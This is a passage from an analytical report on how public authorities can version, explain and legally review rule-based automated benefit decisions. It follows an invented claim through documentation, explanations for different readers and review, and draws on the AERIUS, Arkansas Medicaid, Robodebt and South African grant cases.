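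He would also like a special court to rule on invented cases before a system goes live. Its rulings would carry less authority than real judgments, but they would help with questions like Dina's, where competent lawyers disagree. The court would have to hear someone argue for the people likely to lose, since an invented claimant can't appear.

After a change, the authority can run closed cases through the old and new versions and compare the results. Suppose parliament raises the income limit for Anna's allowance from 20,000 to 21,000 euros. Of 50,000 closed cases, 1,900 change from refusal to approval, all with incomes from 20,000 up to 21,000, as the team expected. If another 40 change from approval to refusal, the update has introduced an error, because a higher limit cannot make anyone ineligible.

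However, past decisions may themselves be wrong. If the old program was wrong about lodgers and the new one repeats the mistake, the replay will show no difference. The replay also omits people who never applied, and it may omit facts that the old system didn't collect. If Bram's rental contract was never in the file, the replay can't show what the authority would have decided had it known about the lodger.

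### What a program can prove about the rules

Software can check some properties for every possible case, not just those in the test set. Zuurmond and colleagues describe three checks used with ALEF. Path checks find elements that the system never uses, assignment checks find variables that never receive a value, and logical checks find rules whose conditions contradict each other. A rule that required an income both below 1,000 and above 1,500 euros would fail the logical check, because nobody could meet it. The authority can also use the list of links to confirm that every provision has a rule or a reason for not having one.

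But a rule under which a person lives alone if the register lists exactly three other adults would pass all of these checks.

Merigoux suggests going further and proving that the detailed rules achieve what the legislature intended. One article of the French Social Security Code provides that family benefits depend on household income and the number of dependent children, and another contains the formula. A program could prove that the formula depends on both, which would catch a formula that ignored the number of children. The intention is easy to state in this case, though, because the Code itself contains it.

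The supplement statute is less helpful. A program could prove that nobody's supplement rises when their income rises, but this is true whether the system averages or calculates month by month. It could also try to prove that everyone with a month below 1,500 euros receives something. That is true when the system calculates month by month, but with averaging, a person who earns 900, 2,400 and 1,200 euros receives nothing, so the proof would fail. Whether that makes averaging unlawful depends on whether the statute promises a supplement for every low month, which is what the lawyers were arguing about.

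According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, one of RegelSpraak's claimed design choices is that an executable rule has a single unambiguous result. This is useful in a program, but it is a property of the encoded rule, not of the legal provision behind it.

### Rebuilding the day of a decision

A court that reviews Dina's case in December 2026 needs the system as it was when the authority decided her claim, say on 10 July. Developers often keep old versions of the code, but the code alone may not be enough.

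In ALEF, each rule has a validity period, which developers can set by day or by year. Parameter values such as an income limit have their own periods. Each request includes a date or a tax year, and the engine uses only the rules valid then. If the limit for Anna's allowance rises on 1 January 2027, the system will still apply the old limit to a claim for December that an official handles in February.

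Retroactive corrections cause more trouble. Suppose that in November an appeal body rejects averaging, and the authority introduces the month-by-month calculation for all benefit months from March. In December, a search for the April rule will return the corrected version, which pays Dina 180 euros, but the court wants to know why she received 60. Each version of a rule therefore needs two sets of dates, one for the benefit months it covers and one for the days on which the system used it. The court can then look up the April rule as it stood in the system on 10 July.

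Data definitions need the same dates. Suppose that, instead of changing the averaging rule, the authority redefines "monthly income" on 1 October to exclude holiday pay. If somebody reruns Dina's claim with the July rules and the October definition, the program uses 1,200 euros for May instead of 2,100 and awards her 240. The rule is identical to the one that gave her 60, so comparing the two versions of the code would not explain the difference.

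Default values are easy to overlook. In ALEF, a developer can set the default for an empty input field in the description of the incoming message instead of in a rule. If the authority archives only its rules, it may lose the default that determined the outcome for people who left the field blank.

The simplest solution is to give the rules, parameter values, data definitions, defaults, decision records and tests a common release number, and to store that number with each decision along with the facts the system used. The version of the inference engine should also be stored, because the order in which an engine applies the rules can affect the ground for a refusal. A program can then compare the dates of the rules and the decision records and list every day when a rule was in use without a valid record.

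The authority should also check that the archive works. Once a year, it could rebuild 200 old decisions from the archive and compare them with the letters it sent at the time. If some differ, part of the old system is missing from the archive or has the wrong date, and staff who remember how the system changed may still be there to find the error.

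## Explaining a single decision to different readers

An expert can use the release number and the stored facts to rebuild the calculation that gave Dina 60 euros. Dina needs a shorter explanation that she can read in a few minutes and use to decide whether to appeal.

### From a trace to an explanation

Suppose the trace of her claim has 40 lines. Most of them record conditions that nobody disputes, such as her age and the date of her claim. The lines about money look like this:

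```
income_apr =  900.00   payroll register
income_may = 2100.00   payroll register
income_jun = 1200.00   payroll register
avg_income = 1400.00   rule 4a
shortfall  =  100.00   rule 4b
supplement =   60.00   rule 4c  (3 x 20.00)
```

A caseworker or program that turns this into an explanation first has to select the steps that mattered. A simple test is to change one item and see whether the result changes. If Dina had been a year older, she would still have received 60 euros, so the explanation can leave out her age. If the register had shown 1,800 euros for May instead of 2,100, she would have received 120 euros, so the explanation should include that figure. The choices to use an average and to count holiday pay also changed her result, so the explanation should mention both, even though the trace has no line about holiday pay.

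The changes have to be realistic. Dina would have received nothing if she lived abroad, but nobody doubts where she lives. Lawyers also leave out points that nobody disputes. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) describes a method taught in law schools that starts by identifying the issue, usually one point in dispute, and then explains how the law resolves it. This suits a court, where the parties have already said what they disagree about. An authority writes to Dina before she has raised any objection, so it has to work out what she might dispute.

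The next step is to put the selected lines into legal terms. `avg_income` means nothing to Dina, so the program needs a stored phrase for it. The phrase should use the statute's words so she can find them there, but those words alone can mislead her. "Your monthly income was 1,400 euros" makes a debatable reading of the statute look like a fact about her. "We calculated your monthly income as an average over three months, which gave 1,400 euros" uses the same term and shows how the authority interpreted it.

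Finally, each step needs a link to its provision and its decision record. The average links to section 4 and the record on averaging (numbered R31, for example), and the May figure links to the record on holiday pay (R32). If a step has no record, the explanation should show that the record is missing instead of citing only the provision.

A language model could write the text. Billi (2025), in *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability*, tried this by giving GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, traces from a system on the rights of criminal suspects. At first the model left out relevant facts and interpreted legal terms too broadly or too narrowly, such as "essential" documents, which suspects can have translated. The results improved when Billi set a fixed structure and supplied the legal articles. The text then also mentioned a right to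 challenge the quality of a translation. The EU directive grants that right, but the system had not derived it from its rules.

In a letter to Dina, an addition like that could give her a reason the authority never relied on. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. A program can also compare every amount, date and provision in a draft with the trace and reject the draft if any of them don't match. That check would miss a stretched legal term, so lawyers should approve fixed wording for the terms that decide cases.

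### Ten questions at the Dutch tax administration

Zuurmond and colleagues start from the question a reader wants to ask. They distinguish ten types, five about a particular decision and five about the system in general. Applied to Dina's claim, they might look like this:

| Type | What the answer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What | The decision and the input | What did I get, and which figures did you use? |
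| Why | The reasoning behind the decision | Why did I get 60 euros? |
| Why not | The reason for not reaching another decision | Why didn't I get 180 euros? |
| What if | The decision if an input changes | What if my holiday pay had arrived in July? (240 euros) |
| How to | A way to reach a desired decision when some inputs are still open | I earned 900 euros in April and expect 1,200 in June. What can I earn in May and still get something? (Less than 2,400 euros) |
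| Input | The data the system can use | Does the system use my bank balance? |
| Output | The decisions the system can make | Can it refuse a claim completely? |
| How | The general way the system reaches a decision | How does it calculate monthly income? |
| Visualisation | A simplified picture of the model | Which rules depend on the payroll register? |
| Whether | Whether the system meets a requirement | Does it use every month of the claim? |

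To answer such questions, the method copies the models from ALEF, the administration's software for writing and testing rules, into a graph database, which stores items as points and the relations between them as lines. The points include variables, rules, and the system's input and output messages. A line might show that a rule uses one variable to derive another. For a particular decision, the program fills in the variables with the values for the person concerned. It can then answer "why" by following the lines back from the result to the rule that produced it and the conditions that rule relied on.

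Zuurmond and colleagues demonstrate explanations for two groups of staff, using the system that calculates interest on tax assessments. Experts who build the model get a diagram to use alongside the text editor. If the system cannot derive an output, such as the start date of the interest period, a table and a diagram help them find the missing connection. Legal support staff answer taxpayers' questions. When a taxpayer asks why they owe interest, the screen shows the rule on late payment with a link to the law, the conditions the case met, and a diagram of how those conditions led to the result. The staff member then explains this to the taxpayer.

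The graph stores relations but cannot calculate, so readers can use it to answer "what" and "why" questions but not "what if" or "why not". This is a serious gap for someone like Dina, who is likely to ask why she didn't get more. Zuurmond and colleagues suggest connecting the graph to the running system, which could recalculate a case with different figures. They describe no trial with taxpayers or judges, so the case shows what explanations the method can produce but not whether the people affected would understand them.

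None of the ten questions covers why the authority chose the rule's content. For Dina, the answers to both "why" and "how" stop at the average. An eleventh question, "Why this rule?", would have to lead to record R31. The graph could include a link to that record, because rule writers in ALEF can already attach a source to each rule.

### When the rules reach no conclusion

Sometimes there is no decision to explain because a fact is missing. The framework in *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) also covers this case. In its example, a police force wants to know whether EU law allows it to share or process certain data. An officer describes the situation in a form, and the system compares it with rules taken from EU legislation.

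The framework encodes each provision in two parts, one to test whether the provision applies and one to test whether the situation complies with it. For example, Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies when the police process sensitive personal data such as health records. To comply, the processing must be strictly necessary, include safeguards, and rest on one of three grounds. If the rules that the situation satisfies all support the same answer, the system suggests that answer and cites the rules' legal sources as the justification.

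If rules contradict each other, the system shows them to the officer and prompts the officer to choose which should prevail. It adds the answer as a temporary rule and sends it to an expert for validation. A benefits authority should not copy this feature as it stands, because a caseworker would be making an interpretive choice, even if only provisionally, and the case should wait for the expert instead.

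A case remains undecided when some provisions apply but the situation satisfies none of them. The system then turns each applicable rule into a decision tree, with one condition at each branching point, and looks for the conditions that fail. Suppose the authority has neither a register entry nor a tax assessment for Anna, the housing allowance applicant. A simple search stops at the first failure, so the system requests her household details and detects that her income is also missing only after she answers. The improved search removes each failed condition, and any later conditions that depend on it, and tests the rest until nothing else fails. The system can then request both facts from Anna at once.

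A specific request for information helps an applicant much more than an unexplained refusal. However, the search lists failed conditions without separating facts nobody has entered from facts that count against the user. *Decision Support in Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Aussenac-Gilles and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, designed but not yet implemented, that would have highlighted fields that needed "a different value" for the situation to comply. An officer who learns that the "necessary" box is the only unmet condition for permission may be tempted to tick it. A benefits system should ask for missing facts and leave entered facts unchanged unless the applicant says they are wrong.

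There is little evidence that the framework works. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues describe their tests as "limited to proof-of-concepts" and plan larger ones with real data. In 2024 they tested the encoding of Article 10 on about twenty invented situations. One of the article's three grounds is that the person has manifestly made the data public. The first encoding accepted this ground if any of the sensitive data were public, so a file that combined a public post about someone's religion with their confidential medical record could pass. The team noticed the error in the test results and changed the rule to require all the sensitive data to be public.

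### Are rules transparent by nature?

A reader who can follow every step of a rule-based system may still miss an error in the encoded rule. This limits the argument that people often give for preferring such systems to machine learning. An explanation generated from the first encoding of Article 10 could have cited the right article, listed the conditions the program had checked and correctly reported that the program found them satisfied, even though the encoded rule was wrong. The citation would have made the error harder to suspect.

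A trace can also be too long to read easily. If a system applies 25 rules to each of four family members for each of 12 months, the trace has 1,200 lines. A good selection of these lines is readable, but whoever programs the selection also decides what the reader doesn't see. The authority should therefore provide the full trace on request.

A trace also ends where the data enter the system. For Dina's May income, it shows only "2,100, payroll register", not which employer reported the figure or whether it includes an earlier month's wages that arrived late. Some inputs come from another program. Suppose a rule sends a claim to an inspector if a machine-learning model gives it a risk score above 0.7. The trace then shows that the score triggered the inspection, but not how the model produced it. The authority can extend the trace by storing who supplied each figure, when, and what it includes.

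Even short rules are not always easier to understand than other explanations. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reviews studies that compare if-then rules with weights, which show how much each factor contributed to a result. Some found that rules helped people predict a program's output with less effort, while broader studies found that weights worked better. These studies mostly concern explanations of machine-learning models, so they are only indirect evidence about legal rules.

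Rules can also make a problem look simpler than it is. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, gave 84 people advice labelled as coming from either a human or an expert system. Participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was labelled as coming from an expert system and took the form of rules.

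### Do explanations help people notice errors?

In a later experiment, Dijkstra gave 71 people incorrect advice from an expert system (*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, 1999). Thirty-six of them agreed with it every time. They reported less mental effort and remembered less than the others, and Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice.

Explanations do not reliably help people recognize when a system's advice is wrong. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested rules and examples as explanations of advice on managing diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but both kinds of explanation persuaded them to follow advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance.

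In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment published in 2026, explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants overrode 40.0 per cent of incorrect advice without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Suppose caseworkers behaved in the same way, and a system proposed 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. With explanations, caseworkers would accept about 45 more of the 950 correct proposals. They would catch 19 of the 50 errors, compared with 20 without explanations. Because overall accuracy would improve, an authority could easily conclude that explanations help its staff check the system, even though the staff would be no better at finding mistakes.

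The effect of an explanation seems to depend on the reader's experience. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that written explanations were especially convincing to people who had not used AI before, whether or not the AI was right. Experienced users were less easily misled. Professional experience can work differently. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers and found that the officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgement, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. If a caseworker would also have averaged Dina's income, the system's result will look right to them with or without an explanation.

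Some results are more encouraging. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, in which people relied less on the AI when it was confident but wrong if they saw rule-based explanations rather than examples. In a parole experiment with 48 participants, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that pictures of the AI's bias led to fairer decisions. However, the pictures did not significantly reduce people's tendency to defer to the system, and they made the platform harder to use.

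Feedback may help caseworkers more than explanation does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people learned how far to rely on an assistant only if someone told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Caseworkers usually hear nothing more about a claim they have decided unless the applicant appeals. An authority should therefore tell them when an appeal body overturns a decision they approved, and why.

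None of these experiments tested whether participants could find a wrong interpretation in an encoded statute, and most dealt with predictions or everyday advice. They therefore cannot show how often a trained caseworker would notice that "monthly income" has two readings. Still, they give an authority good reason to test whether an explanation helps readers find errors before treating it as a safeguard.

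Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor test of its quality. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used an assistant that taught chess to show that most explanations increase satisfaction, regardless of their quality or correctness. Trust is a poor measure for the same reason. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, on a mock version of a Dutch police tool that assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops (Utrecht University, *Increasing trust in the police*). Explanations increased trust whatever their form, and in the first experiment they also made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

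Collenette and colleagues asked lawyers working with the European Court of Human Rights to rate a program that assesses whether the court can accept a case. Three lawyers took part in a pilot and 14 in a larger survey. Most of the 14 agreed that the explanations justified the program's decisions, but the survey did not test whether the lawyers could spot a wrong result. One respondent wanted references to key cases or fuller reasons from the case law, which is the kind of information a decision record contains.

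An authority could run a better test by planting errors. It might give 40 caseworkers the same 20 invented claims, including five with a wrong fact and five in which the program applies a wrong rule. Only half the caseworkers would see explanations, and the authority would count how many errors each group found. It could test applicants the same way by asking what, if anything, they would challenge.

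### Three explanations of Dina's claim

The authority can produce all three explanations below from the same trace and the same records. Dina would receive this one:

> You will receive a supplement of 60 euros for April to June 2026. The supplement is for people whose monthly income is below 1,500 euros. We calculate monthly income as an average over the months you claim for. The payroll register shows 900 euros for April, 2,100 for May and 1,200 for June, including holiday pay. Your average was 1,400 euros, which is 100 euros below the limit. We pay 20 per cent of that difference, or 20 euros, for each of the three months. Please tell us if any of these figures are wrong. You can appeal until 21 August 2026, including if you disagree with how we calculate income. Our website explains why we use an average (record R31) and why we count holiday pay (record R32).

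The official who checks the proposed decision needs to know where it could go wrong:

> The system proposes a supplement of 60 euros for April to June 2026 under section 4 of the Supplement Act. Check the May figure of 2,100 euros, which is much higher than the other two. The register lists pay by date of payment and does not show when the person did the work, so ask about late wages and corrections by the employer. Every 100 euros recorded in error reduces the supplement by 20 euros. The system averages income over the claim (R31) and counts holiday pay (R32). If this produces an unreasonable result in an unusual case, refer the proposal to the legal department instead of approving it.

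The appeal body needs the legal choice and its consequences:

> The authority interprets "monthly income" in section 4, first sentence, as the average over the months claimed. The Director-General approved this reading on 12 January 2026 (R31). The authority rejected the alternative of treating each month separately, although its legal department considered that closer to the wording. No court or appeal body had decided the point by then. Based on the register figures of 900, 2,100 and 1,200 euros, the applicant receives 60 euros under the approved reading and would receive 180 under the rejected one. If holiday pay did not count (R32), she would receive 240 euros under either reading. In a test on 10,000 closed claims, 1,200 people would have received less with averaging than with each month treated separately. The full trace and the rules in use on 10 July 2026 are attached.

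Dina's letter is accurate and states that the system averages, but it does not mention that the authority's own lawyers considered another reading defensible, or that this reading would have given her three times as much. She could find this in record R31, but only if she followed the link and recognised her own figures in the example.

The authority has reasons to leave rejected readings out of a decision letter. It has made many interpretive choices, and a letter that listed every rejected reading would be unreadable. If a rejected reading would have given a higher amount, some people would also think the authority owed them that amount. Billi assumes that citizens may want only the outcome, while judges need to know how the law was interpreted. That may be true of many people who are satisfied with a decision, but someone considering an appeal needs to know what she could argue.

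Telling Dina how a different fact would have changed the result would not explain the averaging rule to her, just as it would not explain the household rule to Anna. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses how far such explanations help people contest decisions.

The experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, distinguished describing a system from justifying it. The study points out that explaining individual decisions cannot empower citizens if the policy built into the system is at fault. Dina's letter describes the averaging policy, but its justification is only on a website. An applicant with a lawyer will probably find the rejected reading anyway, so leaving it out of the letter mainly disadvantages people who appeal without help.

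The authority can keep the letter short by mentioning a rejected reading only if its own record calls that reading defensible and it would have given this applicant a better result. A program can check this by recalculating the claim. For Dina, the addition would be brief:

> The Act can also be read as treating each month separately. Under that reading, you would have received 180 euros. Our reasons for using an average instead are in record R31.

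With 100,000 claims a year, about 12,000 letters would include such a passage about averaging. If one recipient in 20 appealed because of it, the authority would have about 600 more appeals a year. These would add considerably to its workload, although they would all raise the same question of law. Admitting doubt might also reduce trust in the authority. The Dutch police experiments don't show whether it would, because they did not test an explanation that mentioned a defensible alternative. But if people trust a decision only because they don't know about the other reading, the authority has a weak claim to that trust.

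## How an appeal body or court can test the result

Dina appeals on 3 August 2026. She writes that 60 euros seems very little for a spring with two bad months, and she doesn't mention averaging because she hasn't followed the link to record R31. The appeal body now has to find out whether the decision was right. It has her letter, the facts the system used, and an archive of the rules as they stood on 10 July.

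### Seven steps

A reviewer can work in this order:

1. Establish which release of the rules, data definitions and default values produced the decision.
2. Check the facts with the appellant and with whoever supplied them.
3. Run the case again on the stored facts, then on the corrected ones.
4. Find the rule that decided the outcome by changing one rule or definition at a time.
5. Compare that rule with its decision record, and the record with the statute.
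6. Decide what the statute means, if the reviewer has the power to do so.
7. Ask the authority who else received a decision under the same rule.

The reviewer checks the version first because the rules may have changed since July. Suppose the appeal body then learns from the appellant's employer that it reported 300 euros too much for May. With the right figure, she would receive 120 euros under the July release instead of 60. Correcting the amount may not be enough, because under the month-by-month reading she would receive 180 euros, since her May income is above the limit with either figure. If the authority misread the Act, she is still 60 euros short, and other people who never appealed are underpaid too. The reviewer should stop after correcting the facts only if the appellant then receives as much as she would under any defensible reading.

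Running the case again doesn't always require the software, since a claim like Dina's takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In a larger case, the authority can run the program and give both sides the output. If the archived release doesn't reproduce the amount in the letter, the authority has to explain the difference or decide the claim again by hand.

The comparison in step 5 can expose three kinds of fault. The program may not do what the record describes, in which case a developer has to repair it. The recorded interpretation of the statute may be wrong. Or the interpretation may be possible, but the person who approved it had no power to add such a condition, which better reasons can't fix.

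An appeal body can often replace the decision with its own, while a court in many countries can only annul it and send the case back. Neither can usually reopen the cases of people who didn't appeal, so somebody has to ask about those cases. In the Norwegian disability benefit case, a lawyer's report about one recipient led the ombudsman to a fault built into the system. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) caution in *Evolving AI-based automation* that a faulty decision may point to a faulty system, but that some of that system's decisions may still be lawful. For example, a claimant with steady wages gets the same supplement whether the authority averages those wages or not. The authority therefore has to recalculate the old claims to find out how many were wrong.

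### AERIUS: a published number that nobody could trace

AERIUS is Dutch software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on protected nature areas. A national nitrogen programme that began in 2015 required authorities to use it when they granted permits. In December 2015 the province of North Brabant permitted six livestock farms near two bogs to operate or expand. A group whose volunteers look after the bogs appealed, partly because outsiders could hardly see the assumptions and calculations behind the national programme.

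In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, explained that people who cannot check how a partly automated decision was made face a "black box" and are at a disadvantage in court. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind such decisions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that outsiders could assess them, or have someone else assess them, and dispute them with reasons.

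The Council then tested the assumptions one by one. The programme let new projects use the nitrogen that farms would no longer emit once they closed, so the amount available depended on how many farms would close. The provinces had supplied percentages in July 2014, and a public fact sheet listed them, but readers could not check them. When the group asked where the percentages came from, the province cited a research report, but the Council found that nobody could derive them from that report. At the hearing, the province added that it had compared them with another report, and the Council found this comparison insufficient too.

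Despite its criticism, the Council thought the ministers could probably repair the defects. It told them to supply the missing justification and make certain calculations available. It let the farmers keep using their permits at their own risk while it referred questions of European law to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Council imposed the duty "in this case", under nature conservation law that tolerates no reasonable doubt about harm, although the judgment is often cited as a general rule for automated decisions. Benefits law has no such standard. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, criticised legal journals for overlooking this part of the ruling. The rule still spread to other cases. In July 2018 the Council applied the same requirements in a case about a motorway link near Rotterdam (Raad van State, 2018). A month later the Dutch Supreme Court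 used very similar wording about the automated valuation of homes for tax.

The nitrogen programme itself failed for another reason. In May 2019 the Council ruled that authorities could not base permits on it, because it relied on uncertain future improvements in nature. Disclosure had helped the group argue its case, but even perfect documentation would not have made the programme lawful.

A technical review of AERIUS shows why an appellant needs to see the policy choices behind a calculation as well as the calculation itself. RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, concluded that the program worked correctly but found no justification for several policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than in other policy areas.

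### Arkansas: the program differed from its design

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person received under Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. The state then switched to an algorithm. A nurse filled in a long questionnaire, and the algorithm used some of the answers to place the person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

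The letters announcing such cuts gave the new number of hours and little else. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal and state courts, and its lawyers obtained the details of the algorithm through the litigation. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software company had used a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, in most cases reducing their hours.

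The state could have found these errors before the first cut by comparing the program with the design it was supposed to follow, without interpreting any vague terms. Other problems lay in the questionnaire. In one case Lecher describes, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, since the person had no foot. That answer may be literally true, and rerunning the rules would not have exposed it.

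The federal court found that the letters did not explain the cuts adequately. The state courts looked at how the department had introduced the algorithm. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected the people who had sued. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the department from using the algorithm because the department had not properly notified the public of the new rule. The state later adopted a different assessment.

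The judge therefore never had to decide how many hours Dobbs needed. A procedural challenge is attractive to appellants because they can win without understanding the algorithm, but the authority can then repeat the procedure properly and adopt much the same rule.

### Robodebt: an average is not evidence

The Australian scheme compared benefit records with annual income from the tax office. Suppose a student earned 26,000 dollars between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The program would have averaged her income over the year's 26 fortnights, giving 1,000 dollars a fortnight. It would then have calculated a debt as if she had earned that amount in each fortnight on benefits, although she earned nothing in those fortnights.

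The Australian case differs from Dina's, although the arithmetic is similar. Dina's statute leaves open what "monthly income" means, so lawyers could argue about her average as a reading of the law. Australian law was based on what a person had actually earned in a given fortnight. The Australian average was a guess about those facts, because fortnightly earnings can't be worked out from an annual total unless the person's pay was steady.

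Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government did not defend the method, and in late 2019 it agreed to orders declaring the demand invalid because the decision-maker had no material that could show she owed the money. The court never had to hold a trial about the software, because it was enough to ask what evidence supported the fortnightly figures.

Reviewers had asked the same question much earlier. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears social security appeals, decided that an average alone could not prove a debt. Other appellants won on similar grounds. But the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions of this kind, and the government did not change the system, so each win helped only the person who had appealed. The government did not appeal either, so no higher court ruled on the point for more than two years.

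At the time of a class action settlement in 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected around 750 million of that amount. It paid 112 million in compensation under the settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further 475 million. The royal commission recommended that the tribunal publish its first-level social security decisions if they contain significant conclusions of law or have implications for policy. Publishing them would cost very little compared with these sums. An appeal body that skips step 7 can handle each case very well and still leave the error in place.

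### South Africa: what counts as income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with no other means of support. It now pays 370 rand a month. People had to apply online. The social security agency then checked them against government databases and asked the banks how much money had come into the applicants' accounts that month. The agency refused anyone who had received more than 624 rand. If the two checks conflicted, the bank check prevailed.

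The regulations exclude people who receive enough "income or financial support" but define neither term. The system treated every deposit as income. Suppose a woman earns 100 rand and her sister sends her 600 rand to buy medicine for their mother. The bank reports 700 rand, and the agency refuses the grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), in which the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains the case, gives temporary loans as another example of such deposits.

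The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants took the government to the High Court in Pretoria. They produced no source code. According to Daily Maverick (2026), they brought 79 testimonies about how the rules worked in practice, while the department maintained that bank verification was among its most effective and accurate methods. Bank verification may well have been accurate about deposits, but the dispute was about whether a deposit is income.

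In the judgment of 23 January 2025, Twala (2025) defined income as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money to which the person has a legal right. A gift from a sister therefore counts as neither. The judge declared the database and bank checks invalid, required the agency to accept applications at its offices, and allowed new evidence on appeal. Until then, an applicant who appealed could not submit anything that had been missing from the application, so she could not show what a deposit was for.

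Twala did not object to the question on the application form about all money received in the past month, including gifts. The agency could ask about gifts as long as it did not count them as income. A reviewer who looks only at what data a system collects would have missed this distinction.

The government complained that the organisations had chosen the wrong procedure. A formal review would have required the government to file a record of how it made the regulations, with reasons. The judge replied that the government had filed several rounds of affidavits and could have explained itself in any of them. The judgment relies on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that a government defending a social policy must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and its reasons for the option it chose, which is close to what a decision record contains.

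Some parts of the judgment are less convincing. It infers that the government kept the checks to save money, partly because approvals fell from 10.9 to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. But the qualifying rules changed in the same month, so the fall doesn't show how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The often-quoted estimate that about a third of eligible people were refused comes from a 2021 report, which predates the current rules. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the organisations also cited a 99 per cent rejection rate in appeals. That rate is weak evidence of whether the first decisions were right, because the appeal process excluded the evidence that might have changed the result.

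The remedy is also broad. The organisations had proposed a narrower alternative that would have required the agency to report within six months on how it would fix the bank check and to ignore the check's results until then. The court instead struck down both checks, which left the agency with the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire, although the court accepted that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud.

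The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) reports that the court admitted the Global Center on AI Governance, where Gaffley works, to advise it on the risks of automation. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026) reports that the National Treasury estimated that expanding the grant would cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and that the judges questioned whether an online-only system unfairly excludes people without phones or digital skills. The court had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the department cannot complete its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules. An appeal normally suspends an order of this kind,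 so the January 2025 win has so far changed little for applicants.

### When an official relied on a recommendation

In each of these cases the program largely determined the result. If an official decided after reading the program's recommendation, a reviewer can also ask whether the official knew enough to rely on it.

The duty to inquire in English law goes back to a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to help, and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. He had not found out whether the council could select pupils without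 the teachers' help.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that the duty of reasonable inquiry also applies when an official relies on AI. Britain's special safeguards for automated decisions don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, which leaves a gap that this older duty could fill. On this view, an authority must look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much it has to find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the output.

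The legal standard for an authority's inquiries is low. The authority decides for itself how far to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this is sufficient and suggests stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more important information about that system becomes to a rational decision. That is plausible, but it leaves a lot to the individual judge.

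Suppose an official refuses Anna's housing allowance on the system's recommendation. If the authority had checked 500 refusals and found that in 60 of them the other adult in the household had already moved out, it would struggle to defend signing the next refusal without a telephone call. If it had never checked any, Anna could argue that it lacked information it plainly needed. The duty to check should fall mainly on the authority, since a caseworker with 40 files a day can't investigate a population register. Galetta and Hofmann make the related point that the official who gives final approval often has no practical way to repeat the investigation.

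Authorities may respond with a standard paragraph stating that they have assessed the system and found it reliable. A reviewer should ask for the assessment itself.

If the decision rests on a wrong reading of the law, Anna would do better to argue error of law than a failure to inquire. English courts normally decide for themselves what a statute means, so an official who misunderstood "lives alone" has made an error of law, however carefully they inquired. The duty to inquire helps her most when the problem is in the data, such as an out-of-date register.

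### If there is no record

Suppose the authority averages Dina's income but has no record R31. Her lawyer will argue that the authority should lose because only the authority could have documented the choice, it applied it to thousands of people, and it has little reason to keep a record if it can win without one. The Council of State's concern about the unequal position of the parties supports this argument.

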